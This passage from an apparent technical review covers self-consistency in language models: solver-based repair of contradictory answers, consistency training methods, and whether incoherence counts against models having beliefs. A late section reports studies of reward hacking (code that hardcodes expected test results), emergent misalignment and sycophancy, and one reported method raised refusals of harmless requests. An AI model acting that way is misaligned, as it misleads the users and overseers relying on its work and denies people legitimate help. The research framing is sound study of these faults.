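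They switched sampling off, so their results don't include variation between repeated runs. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) measured this variation by asking the same questions about medical images three times at temperature 0.8. Reasoning lowered agreement between runs by 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL.

Other experiments that turned reasoning on and off found that it helped in some areas and not in others. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that reasoning made three of five frontier models more consistent in their judgments across people's demographic traits, and made none less consistent. But *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B gave sources with impossible statistics about as much weight as sources with valid ones, with reasoning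 on or off, apparently because the models didn't check the statistics even when reasoning.

Whether reasoning protects against social pressure is less clear. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models generally resisted pressure from users better than instruction-tuned ones. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the two groups shifted towards the user by almost the same amount, 11.3 and 11.0 percentage points. The second paper compares products such as o3 with GPT-4.1, so other differences in their training could hide an effect of reasoning or create a false one.

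### Which inconsistencies have shrunk

| Form of inconsistency | State in current models | Controlled comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded maths problems | Much reduced, mostly because models are right more often | Size and reasoning mode, in Qwen 3 |
| Reworded questions about obscure facts | Persists | Reasoning made it worse in four of six sizes of Qwen 3 |
| One "not" in a yes-or-no question | Small | Size, but mostly in older models |
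| "Not" in an open question | Persists in GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 | None known |
| Stacked negations | Much reduced when GPT-5.4 reasons | Reasoning mode |
| Recall in the reverse direction | Small when GPT-5 reasons | Reasoning mode |
| Giving way to a bare objection | Persists | Tuning stage, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters; none known for reasoning mode |
| Confidence that exceeds accuracy | Persists, and tuning makes it worse | Base and tuned versions |
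| Incoherent stated probabilities | Small on simple sums, larger when models must infer a hidden cause | None known for tuning; Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models differ in too many ways |
| Different answers in different languages | Persists | None known for reasoning mode |
| Drift in a choice the model never states | Persists in the models tested | Reasoning mode, with mixed results |

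## Repairing contradictions after the model has answered

Developers can remove many of the remaining contradictions without changing a model's weights, by correcting its answers before anyone uses them. Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a set of related questions and record each answer with a confidence.
2. Find the constraints that tie the answers together and give each one a weight.
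3. Search for the set of answers with the lowest total cost, counting the confidence of every answer it changes and the weight of every constraint it breaks.
4. Return that set in place of the original answers.

Let *a*ᵢ be the model's answer to question *i*, *z*ᵢ the corrected answer, *c*ᵢ the cost of changing it and *w*ⱼ the weight of constraint *j*. The third step is then

$$\min_z\ \sum_i c_i\,\mathbb{1}[z_i \neq a_i] + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[z \text{ breaks constraint } j]$$

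This is a *weighted constraint satisfaction* problem, called weighted MaxSAT when every answer is true or false. No known method solves every large case quickly, but standard solvers can handle the hundreds of statements these systems typically involve. ArbitrageForecaster applies a similar approach to probabilities.

### Which answer to change

Suppose a model says with 90% confidence that a swallow is a bird and with 60% confidence that it has no wings. The constraint is that if it is a bird, it has wings. A natural cost for changing an answer with confidence *p* is its log-odds:

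$$c = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 2.20 for the first answer and 0.41 for the second. If the constraint has a weight of 5, the solver compares four options:

| Corrected answers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Bird, no wings (unchanged) | 5.00 |
| Not a bird, no wings | 2.20 |
| Not a bird, wings | 2.60 |
| **Bird, wings** | **0.41** |

It therefore flips the second answer. If the constraint's weight were below 0.41, the option with the lowest penalty would be to leave the contradiction in place, which is sensible for rules with many exceptions.

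Log-odds have a justification in probability, because if the two confidences are accurate and independent apart from the constraint, the consistent answers with the lowest total penalty are also the most probable. Before the constraint is applied, "bird, wings" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, compared with 0.06 for "not a bird, no wings". But the solver returns only the most probable answers and discards the remaining uncertainty. If the constraint is certain, the probability that the swallow is a bird falls from 90% to 78%, because the low confidence that it has wings also counts against its being a bird.

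Some systems use the confidence itself as the penalty for changing an answer. That gives the same result here, but low-confidence answers add up faster. Changing two answers at 60% would carry a total penalty of 1.2, compared with 0.9 for changing one answer at 90%. With log-odds, it takes six answers at 60% to outweigh one at 90%.

### Where the constraints come from

The best-known systems differ mainly in how they obtain the constraints. For *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) hand-picked rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" from a database of common-sense facts, and added rules that made related categories, such as birds and fish, mutually exclusive. They then asked a question-answering model called Macaw about 85 animals and plants.

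Macaw answered yes far too often, for example when asked whether a poodle is a bathroom. Its answers also made a pine both a plant and a vertebrate. Dropping "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver dropped "vertebrate".

The solver raised consistency, the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfy, from 72.5% to 96.0%. It also raised the F1 score, which penalises both wrong yeses and missed ones, from 69.3% to 85.8%. But the test favours the method, because Kassner and colleagues labelled only some facts by hand and derived the rest of the answer key from the same constraints. Answers that satisfy the constraints are therefore more likely to match the key.

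Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced the hand-picked rules with a second model, which estimates whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, can also choose among several candidate answers to an open question. In one example, a model's top answer is Tbilisi both when it is asked for the capital of Georgia and when it is asked for the capital of Afghanistan. The second model detects the conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the runner-up, Kabul.

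On BeliefBank's facts, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 score from 83.1% to 91.4%. Using the hand-picked rules instead of estimated relations raised it to only 86.2%, though consistency was slightly higher. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that ConCoRD did better because it discards relations estimated with low confidence.

Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, took the constraints from the model's own explanations. They asked GPT-3 to explain why a statement is true and, separately, why it is false, then to explain each explanation in the same way. For example, the explanation that Captain Kirk is a character in *Star Trek* counts against the statement that he is part of *Star Wars*. From the resulting tree of explanations, they kept only branches ending in a statement that GPT-3 treated consistently, affirming it and denying its negation or the reverse. A small inference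 model then judged how the explanations were related, and a solver chose the answer.

Jung and colleagues' method gave 85.2% accuracy on a set of claims called CREAK, compared with 70.5% for a majority vote over 20 explanations. Some of the gain came from the method's inference model rather than GPT-3's own knowledge. On another benchmark, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 65.6% when they replaced the inference model with relations estimated from GPT-3's probabilities.

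*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that has the model both write the rules and check them. REFLEX asks the model why each possible answer might be true, whether it accepts each reason, and whether the reasons imply the answer. It then repeats the process for the reasons and adds the negation of every statement. In one case, the model denied that heating ice leaves a puddle, but accepted that heating ice melts it and that melting leaves a puddle. REFLEX's solver changed the first answer to yes.

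| System | Source of the constraints | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | People | 72.5% → 96.0% | 69.3% → 85.8% (F1) |
| ConCoRD | A model that compares pairs of answers | 83.5% → 92.0% | 83.1% → 91.4% (F1) |
| Maieutic prompting | The model's explanations, plus an inference model | not measured this way | 70.5% (majority vote) → 85.2% |
| REFLEX | Rules that the model writes and accepts | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |

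The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Higher consistency is also close to guaranteed when the score uses the same constraints as the solver, as it does for BeliefBank and REFLEX. The change in accuracy is more informative, and REFLEX produced almost none on any of its three benchmarks. A plausible reason is that rules written by a model add little information that the model lacks, whereas the other systems used outside rules or judgments. The underlying models are all much weaker than current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

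### How a repair spreads an error

A solver works from the model's confidences rather than from facts, so it can also change true answers to fit a false one. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a bat is a bird, 60% confident that it has no feathers and 70% confident that it doesn't lay eggs. The constraints, that birds have feathers and lay eggs, are both correct. The total penalty for changing the two true answers is about 1.25, while the penalty for changing the false one is 2.20. The solver therefore keeps the false answer and changes the other two to match it. The model's answers are now that bats are birds, have feathers and lay eggs, which is consistent but wrong on all three points.

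Another question could reverse this. If the model also says with 80% confidence that bats have no beak, keeping "a bat is a bird" would incur a penalty of 2.64, so the solver drops it and every answer is right. Asking more questions therefore helps when a false belief is isolated, but does harm when the model has several related misconceptions that support each other.

REFLEX made this kind of error when asked which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model correctly rejected river deltas. But it assigned high confidence to the claims that a river delta is a reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct answer to a wrong one. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of REFLEX's wrong answers and attributed about 30% to false beliefs that the solver failed to correct and about another 30% to missing rules. For example,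 REFLEX concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung because it had no rule that one lung is enough.

Weak constraints can also combine to produce a mistake. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. BeliefBank has weak rules that infer an animal from such features, and together they outweighed the correct answer, so the solver changed it to say that a rat is a cat.

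Confidences at least give the solver a reason to prefer one side. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, has a language model rate how well pairs of claims fit together, then splits the claims into an accepted group and a rejected group. If *A* holds the ratings, from −1 for a conflict to 1 for a good fit, the best split maximises

$$-\sum_{u \text{ accepted},\ v \text{ rejected}} A_{uv}$$

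Swapping the two groups leaves this number unchanged, so coherence alone can't show which group to accept. Huntsman applied the method to six claims from the argument between Donald Trump, JD Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy at the White House in February 2025. The best split separated three claims in favour of diplomacy and a ceasefire from three about Russia's record of breaking agreements. To choose between them, he had to treat one claim, about Russia's occupation of Ukrainian territory, as established fact.

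Errors last longer when a system stores its conclusions. *Belief Memory* (2026) points out that AI agents usually save each conclusion as if it were certain, so a mistake can reinforce itself across sessions. It proposes saving probabilities instead. *PACMI* (2026) revives the *truth maintenance system*, an idea from the 1970s, to record which conclusions depend on which premises. If a premise turns out to be false, the system can withdraw the conclusions that depend on it.

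### Newer repair systems

Recent systems often ask the model to reconsider instead of changing its answer for it. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) give models a set of premises, such as the rules for booking meeting rooms, and several questions about what follows from them. The model translates each answer into logic, and a solver checks it against the premises and earlier answers. If the solver finds a conflict, it picks out a small group of clashing answers, which the model uses to propose a revision. After two failed attempts, the software changes the latest answer to "unknown".

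| DeepSeek-R1 | Sets of answers without a contradiction | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 56% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 63% | 86% | 2.75 |
| Check and repair | 94% | 85% | 1.55 |

Majority voting improved accuracy about as much as repair did, but it left most of the contradictions in place. The share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, so repair didn't succeed by giving that answer more often. However, the task suits a solver because the premises contain all the constraints, while ordinary factual questions don't come with a list of rules.

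The form of the feedback can matter a great deal. In *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026), GPT-5.4's answers to 180 logic questions agreed with a reliable reasoning program 43.9% of the time. Feedback that gave just the program's verdict raised this to 97.8%, but feedback with a hint raised it only to 67.2%.

Another approach is to delete claims instead of reversing them. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) introduces QXR, a system for repairing sets of claims collected from documents. A language model judges whether the whole set is consistent. If it isn't, QXR divides the set to find the smallest group that conflicts. When neither half conflicts on its own, the conflict must involve claims from both, so QXR holds one half fixed while it narrows down the other. It then deletes a small number of claims to break every conflict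 it has found.

Deletion limits how far an error can spread. In the bat example, deletion could remove the true claim that bats have no feathers, but it would never add the claim that they do. He et al. warn that deletion can still suppress valid minority evidence.

### Cost, and the alternative of one prompt

Finding the constraints usually takes more computation than solving them. REFLEX builds a network of over 350 statements for each question. Comparing every pair of answers, as ConCoRD's approach can require, takes 435 comparisons for 30 answers and 4,950 for 100. Pairwise comparison can also miss a contradiction. For example, "Ana is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Cal" and "Cal is taller than Ana" can't all be true, but any two of them can. QXR avoids both problems by judging larger groups, and needs on the order of ten calls to find a conflicting pair among 30 claims. Training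 the constraints into the weights removes the extra computation at answer time, and *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) reports that this improves consistency more than ConCoRD does.

The simplest alternative is to put the related questions in one prompt and let the model reconcile its answers. This requires no solver or list of constraints. It made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts almost perfectly coherent, though it didn't help Jev.

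He and colleagues compared QXR with a single prompt that asked for the largest consistent subset of about 30 claims. The single prompt often discarded far too many claims. With Claude Opus 4.6, it kept only 57% of the valid claims in a dataset built from small edits to Wikipedia, while QXR kept 97%. On a second dataset, where the conflicts were often simpler, the single prompt kept 98% and QXR 96%. A single prompt may be enough when the contradictions are easy to see. But these claims came from documents, and a model may find it easier or harder to reconcile its own answers.

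BeliefBank included a test closer to that case. Before each new question, Kassner and colleagues gave Macaw three of its earlier answers about the same animal or plant. Choosing these answers at random left consistency unchanged at about 72%. Choosing ones that might conflict with the new answer raised it to 81%, still well below the solver's 96%. That selection required the list of constraints, so this version is much less simple than a single prompt.

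Reminders can spread errors too. After Macaw had wrongly said that a poodle is not a mammal, a reminder of that answer made it deny that a poodle is a dog. Earlier answers also influence newer models. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a yes or a no as a model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked it something else about chess. The inserted answer affected the next one in all 22 open-weight models he tested. Since Armstrong chose the first answer himself, the effect doesn't depend on whether the model would have given it. When several questions share a prompt, a wrong answer near the beginning could affect the rest. Developers can check for this by asking the same questions in a different order.

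## Training models to agree with themselves

Instead of repairing a model's answers afterwards, *consistency training* changes its weights by rewarding agreement among its outputs on related inputs.

Ordinary training does little to make a model consistent because, as Pres and colleagues observe, it scores each answer separately. It can even reward inconsistency, as Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* for a simple case in which half the writers in the training text affirm a claim and the other half deny it. Suppose those who affirm it wrote 80% of the formal texts and those who deny it wrote 80% of the informal ones. A model that predicts this text as well as possible will affirm the claim with 80% probability when the question is formal and 20% when it is informal, and more text or a larger model wouldn't change this.

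These are good predictions, since the style of a text is evidence about who wrote it, but the style of a user's question is usually no evidence about whether the claim is true. The proof doesn't show how much of the inconsistency in real models arises this way.

### Scoring several answers at once

Pres and colleagues propose training on a score φ that depends on several answers together. The objective is its expected value:

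$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_n}\big[\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_n)\big]$$

The *x*'s are related questions and the *y*'s are the model's separate answers to them. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers satisfy the constraint and −1 if they break it, so the objective is minus the probability of a violation. Computing φ requires a person or another model to judge whether the answers conflict, but it doesn't require an answer key.

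Suppose a model says yes to one wording of a question with probability *a* and to another with probability *b*. The chance that the two answers disagree is

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

Suppose a model answers yes to one wording of a question with probability *a* and to another with probability *b*, and is trained to make its sampled answers disagree less often. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, the answers disagree 44% of the time. Raising either probability makes disagreement less likely when the other is above one half, so training pushes both towards 1. If they had started at 0.4 and 0.2, training would have pushed both towards 0. In both cases, the direction doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Training also makes the model more confident, because even two wordings that each get a yes 70% of the time disagree in 42% of samples.

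The objective has emptier solutions too, such as always saying yes or always declining to answer. Pres and colleagues therefore combine the score with an ordinary training objective, here written as 𝓛:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

λ sets the weight given to consistency. 𝓛 might reward right answers to questions with known answers, so a model that says yes to everything would score badly. It might instead penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. That discourages empty answers but adds no new information about what is true, so any error the original model makes consistently will remain.

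### Keeping the answers that agree

One way to train a model for consistency is to fine-tune it on those of its own answers that agree with each other. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) applies this to disagreements between the answers a model generates and its judgments of them. The researchers kept the cases where the two steps agreed and trained the model on both steps, without any labels. Generation improved by 14% on average and judging by 6.5%, mostly in the first round.

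A filter of this kind works when the two steps make different mistakes. If the model generates right answers with probability *g* and judges answers correctly with probability *v*, and its errors in the two steps are independent, the share of right answers among those it keeps is

$$\frac{gv}{gv + (1-g)(1-v)}$$

With *g* = 0.7 and *v* = 0.8, this is about 90%, so the model learns from better answers than it usually gives. If the judging step accepts every answer the model generates, the share of correct answers stays at 70% and the filter adds nothing. The results broadly fit this reasoning. Generation and judging both improved on arithmetic, where their strengths were complementary. On question answering, judging improved, but generation did no better than with a simpler form of self-training.

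*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) extends the idea to logical consequences. A model trained this way shouldn't give high probability to incompatible statements, and if it gives high probability to a statement, it should do the same for whatever follows from it. The method starts from seed documents, which can come from a trusted source, a user or the model itself. The model generates further text that each seed implies or contradicts, then trains on a logically consistent subset.

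In one of the paper's examples, the model starts from the false statement that country music originated in the United Kingdom and derives that the UK is famous for country music. A new fact should spread this way when the developer wants the model to adopt it, but the training spreads errors in the same way.

### Turning rules and bets into losses

Developers who know the constraints in advance can build them into the training loss. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) treats a model's answers as independent draws from its stated probabilities, and takes the negative logarithm of the chance that they satisfy a rule. For the rule "if A, then B", with probability *p* for A and *q* for B, the loss is

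$$-\log\big(1 - p(1-q)\big)$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of *p* = 0.9 to an albatross being a bird but only *q* = 0.6 to it being an animal. The chance of breaking the rule that birds are animals is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the loss is about 0.45. A small increase in *q* lowers the loss more than twice as much as an equal decrease in *p*. Training therefore mostly changes the less certain answer, much as a solver would. But a model that assigned every premise a probability of zero would also have a loss of zero.

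*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* used this loss to train Macaw, the model from the BeliefBank experiments. With 5–10% of the available facts as training data, it was more accurate and more consistent on unseen conclusions than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. With 75% of the facts, the two were about equal on conclusions, but the model trained on rules did worse on premises. This could be because the loss falls when a model denies premises, but the result doesn't establish the cause.

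For stated probabilities, the loss can be the profit from a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever the outcome. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to answer factual questions and added a penalty for two kinds of guaranteed profit. If *p* is the probability of a claim and *p*′ that of its negation, the first is |*p* + *p*′ − 1| / 2. The second is half the difference between the probabilities the model gives the same claim in two question formats.

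| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty | Facts, penalty and squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit across formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 85% |

The penalty nearly eliminated incoherence on negations, but two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave everything a probability of about 50%. In the other, its probabilities were extreme and consistent with each other but had little relation to the truth.

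These runs already included ordinary training on true facts, so a second term in the objective isn't always enough. Dragonevskiy added a squared-error term for the claims in the bets whose truth value was known, lowered the weight of the penalty and chose the best checkpoint from each run. With these changes, eight of ten runs met the stability standard (last column). The same settings were less reliable for the 7-billion-parameter version, where one of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on yes-or-no facts.

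### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use agreement to label training data without an answer key. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization*, searches for labels that a base model can predict from each other. For a set *D* of examples *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, such as claims marked true or false, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

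The sum measures how well the model can guess each label when the prompt contains all the others. *I*(*D*) counts the contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The search works as follows:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. Where the new label contradicts an old one, choose the consistent combination with the highest score.
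4. Keep the changes if the score has risen. If it has fallen, keep them only with a probability that shrinks during the search.

The sum also has a trivial solution, which is to label everything "true", because identical labels are very easy to predict. Simple rules exclude this, such as the rule that reply A can't be better than reply B while B is also better than A. Without that rule, the search almost always gave every example the same label when the task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

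The table shows accuracy after training Llama models on the resulting labels. The last column shows the accuracy of an older method that tries to tell true statements from false ones based on a model's internal activity, using only logical consistency.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from the search | Logical consistency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
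| Judging claims about popular misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The first two rows use correct labels as the reference, and the third uses one person's opinion for each example. The older method has a different objective, and it also trains a simple classifier on the model's activity instead of fine-tuning the model. But the gap fits the objection, cited by Wen and colleagues, that many features besides truth satisfy the basic rules of logic.

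The method also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 comparisons between replies, then used the labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, another Claude model scored this assistant about as highly as one trained on production-quality human labels. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

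Human labels can also be consistent without being accurate. When five annotators judged which of two blog posts was written by a man, their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. The search was about 80% accurate.

### Answering as if the cue weren't there

*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model to answer as it would have without a cue, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B". As *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes it, the original model first writes a reply *y* to the plain question. The developer then fine-tunes the model to give that reply to versions of the question that contain a cue:

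$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{x\ \text{with a cue}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Irpan and colleagues (2025) instead matched the model's internal activity on the two prompts, a method called *activation consistency training* (ACT). They found that the two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts.

BCT uses a fixed set of replies from the original model, so a model can learn to imitate their wording without learning to ignore the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write new replies to the prompts with cues throughout training. A frozen copy, which sees the plain question, scores each token of the reply. If *y*ₜ is the token, *x*′ the prompt with the cue and *x* the plain prompt, training reduces the average of

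$$\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x') - \log p_{\text{frozen}}(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The researchers trained three models on 14,222 pairs of prompts and tested them on 6,000 others. Before training, the models chose the user's suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time. This fell to 11.2% with BCT and 8.1% with the new method. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b also lost 15 to 35 percentage points on three general benchmarks after BCT, but about 7 at most after the new method. The new method takes more computation because the model has to write fresh replies at every step. Since the frozen copy is its only source of guidance, the method also can't correct answers that the copy gets wrong even when the prompt contains no cue.

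### Right cues lose their influence too

Most tests of these methods use only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignores users' suggestions completely gets a perfect score. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct suggestions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions with four methods: BCT, ACT, a version that matches attention patterns, and a reinforcement learning method that trains the model to choose the suggested letter about as often with the suggestion as without it.

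All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but reduced the influence of right suggestions at least as much. Excluding BCT on Llama, which barely reduced how often the model followed wrong suggestions, following of right suggestions fell 1.10 to 1.36 times as much as following of wrong ones. These figures compare different questions, since a wrong suggestion can do harm only where the model was right and a right one can help only where it was wrong. The researchers therefore also tested both kinds of suggestion on the same questions, all of which the model got wrong without a suggestion, and found that the two kinds lost nearly the same amount of influence.

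This second test is demanding because a model that doesn't know an answer can judge a bare suggestion only by how often users are right. In the training data, the suggestion was wrong for 80% of the questions, and the model learned to give its original answer even when the suggestion was right. Ignoring users' suggestions is reasonable given such data, but it would be a poor policy for a model whose users often know more than it does.

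Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by using the correct answers to choose its training targets, but this preserved more of the influence of wrong suggestions as well as right ones.

The training was also narrow in that every cue came before the question. Each method removed 80–100% of the harmful influence when a test cue came first, but ACT and attention matching removed only 14–28% when it came after the answer options. Training with BCT on cues in several positions extended the benefit to more positions but made it no more selective.

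The models' internal activity suggests that the training reduced the influence of cues without removing its source. Where cues still caused errors, Gupta and colleagues took a few attention heads known to carry cues and reset them to the values they had without a cue. This corrected 60–91% of the errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Both models are small and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

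### Matching self-descriptions to behaviour

Training can also make a model's descriptions of its behaviour agree with what it does. In one example from *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B said it would not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. The paper's method has the model describe its behaviour in one session and respond to a request in another. A judge scores how well the description predicts the response. Reinforcement learning then changes the descriptions, the behaviour or both.

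In one experiment, where the score was exact, a model learned to produce sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, and to state that chance for 50 of them. For another 40, Self-CTRL rewarded the model for stating chances that fitted its own flips. On the last ten coins, which the Self-CTRL training didn't use, the match between stated chances and flips rose from an *R*² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model trained on the true chances for 90 coins reached 0.62.

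In the second experiment, Llama described how it handled ten kinds of sensitive request. The researchers then gave these descriptions to Gemini, which wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the descriptions were accurate.

| What training changed | Refused requests that it should refuse | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 15.0% |
| Descriptions | 92% | not the aim |
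| Behaviour | 62% | 0.5% |
| Both | 91% | 3.5% |

Changing behaviour also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. This would annoy many users, though the researchers call it a small shift.

Self-CTRL also has trivial solutions. Early versions of the model tended to say they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is consistent with almost any behaviour. A model could also say that it refuses every request and then refuse them all. The researchers therefore asked for specific conditions in each description and penalised refusals that the description didn't call for. They also used several judges with different ethical theories, who were more likely to disagree about a vague rule.

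The training data must include both requests the model refuses and requests it complies with. Qwen3 8B rarely refused anything, so a vague description of its behaviour could score as well as a precise one.

### Truth and shared error

Training a model to agree with itself makes it give its most common answer more often. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in seven out of ten wordings of each question. It answers the other 40% correctly in only three out of ten, and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. Training it to always give its most common answer would raise its accuracy from 54% to 60%. But it would then answer the second group of questions wrongly in every wording, so users could no longer discover these errors by rephrasing. Training for agreement across languages increased both the share of facts with the same right answer in every language and the share with the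 same wrong one.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when agreement leads to the truth. They measure how well a whole set of answers fits together by its joint probability:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

The notation omits the questions. A higher χ means someone with access to the model could record the answers in fewer bits, because each answer helps predict the next.

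The set of answers that fits together best may not include the most likely answer to each question. In an example from the paper, 30% of people have mayonnaise with both burgers and fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular, at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. A search for the most coherent pair therefore picks mayonnaise for both. In the same way, related answers can outweigh a model's first guess on a single question.

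Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that rises as the correct answers become more predictable under the pretrained model. Training on agreement should therefore work when the correct answers are the most predictable ones under that model. This condition failed in a test by Wen and colleagues, where the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The rule was simple, but the model did not associate mentioning the sun with a better poem, and the search did no better than guessing.

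The theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size. It assumes that the developer has some correct labels, and its guarantee is loose. If the right answers take 100 bits to describe, the bound requires about 41,000 labelled examples to guarantee 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. The searches by Wen and colleagues did well without any labelled examples, so the guarantee can't be the main reason for their success.

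A stable pattern can also be a bad one. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately trained 108 models to misbehave and then applied seven consistency methods to them, in 602 runs. The models had one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking* is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by writing code that contains the expected test results.
- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that follows narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice.
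- *Spurious correlation* is relying on a misleading clue in the data.
- *Sycophancy* here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for the two methods that compare prompts with and without a cue. The figure in brackets is the share of 20 runs in which the rate fell.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
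| Reward hacking | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

The increase in sycophancy seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who found that the same methods reduced it. Africa and Mani explain that ordinary models usually answer a plain question well, so copying that answer helps. Their own models were already sycophantic, and the answers they copied were often sycophantic too. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the plain prompt in the paper's example is to find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and it contains no opinion to agree with.

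Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking declined because it took many different forms, while sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement. Training a model to agree with itself would then favour sycophancy, the more uniform fault. When they compared two models' replies to the same prompts, the replies differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

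But some of the benefit had little to do with agreement. Training the models on one of their own replies per prompt reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7). Choosing the most confident reply increased sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its draft increased it by 7.8. Using a separate reward model to choose replies by quality also reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy, so the harm may come from selecting replies in general.

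The risk also depends on when developers apply the training. In one comparison, consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed it in instruction-tuned ones (−0.2). Africa and Mani therefore recommend reducing sycophancy before training for consistency, and testing for it again afterwards.

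## Whether inconsistency counts against having beliefs

A model that contradicts itself may have conflicting beliefs, or it may have none at all. The case for the second view rests on two premises:

1. A system has beliefs only if those beliefs largely cohere with one another.
2. The beliefs that language models express don't largely cohere.

If both are true, and expressed beliefs are a fair guide to any real ones, then language models have no beliefs.

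The first premise is old in philosophy. Donald Davidson and David Lewis both treated coherence as a precondition for having any beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Suppose someone tells us that Paris is in France, that France is in Asia, that Paris is the largest city in Europe and that nobody has ever lived there. After enough claims like these, we no longer know what she means by "Paris", so we can't say what she believes about it.

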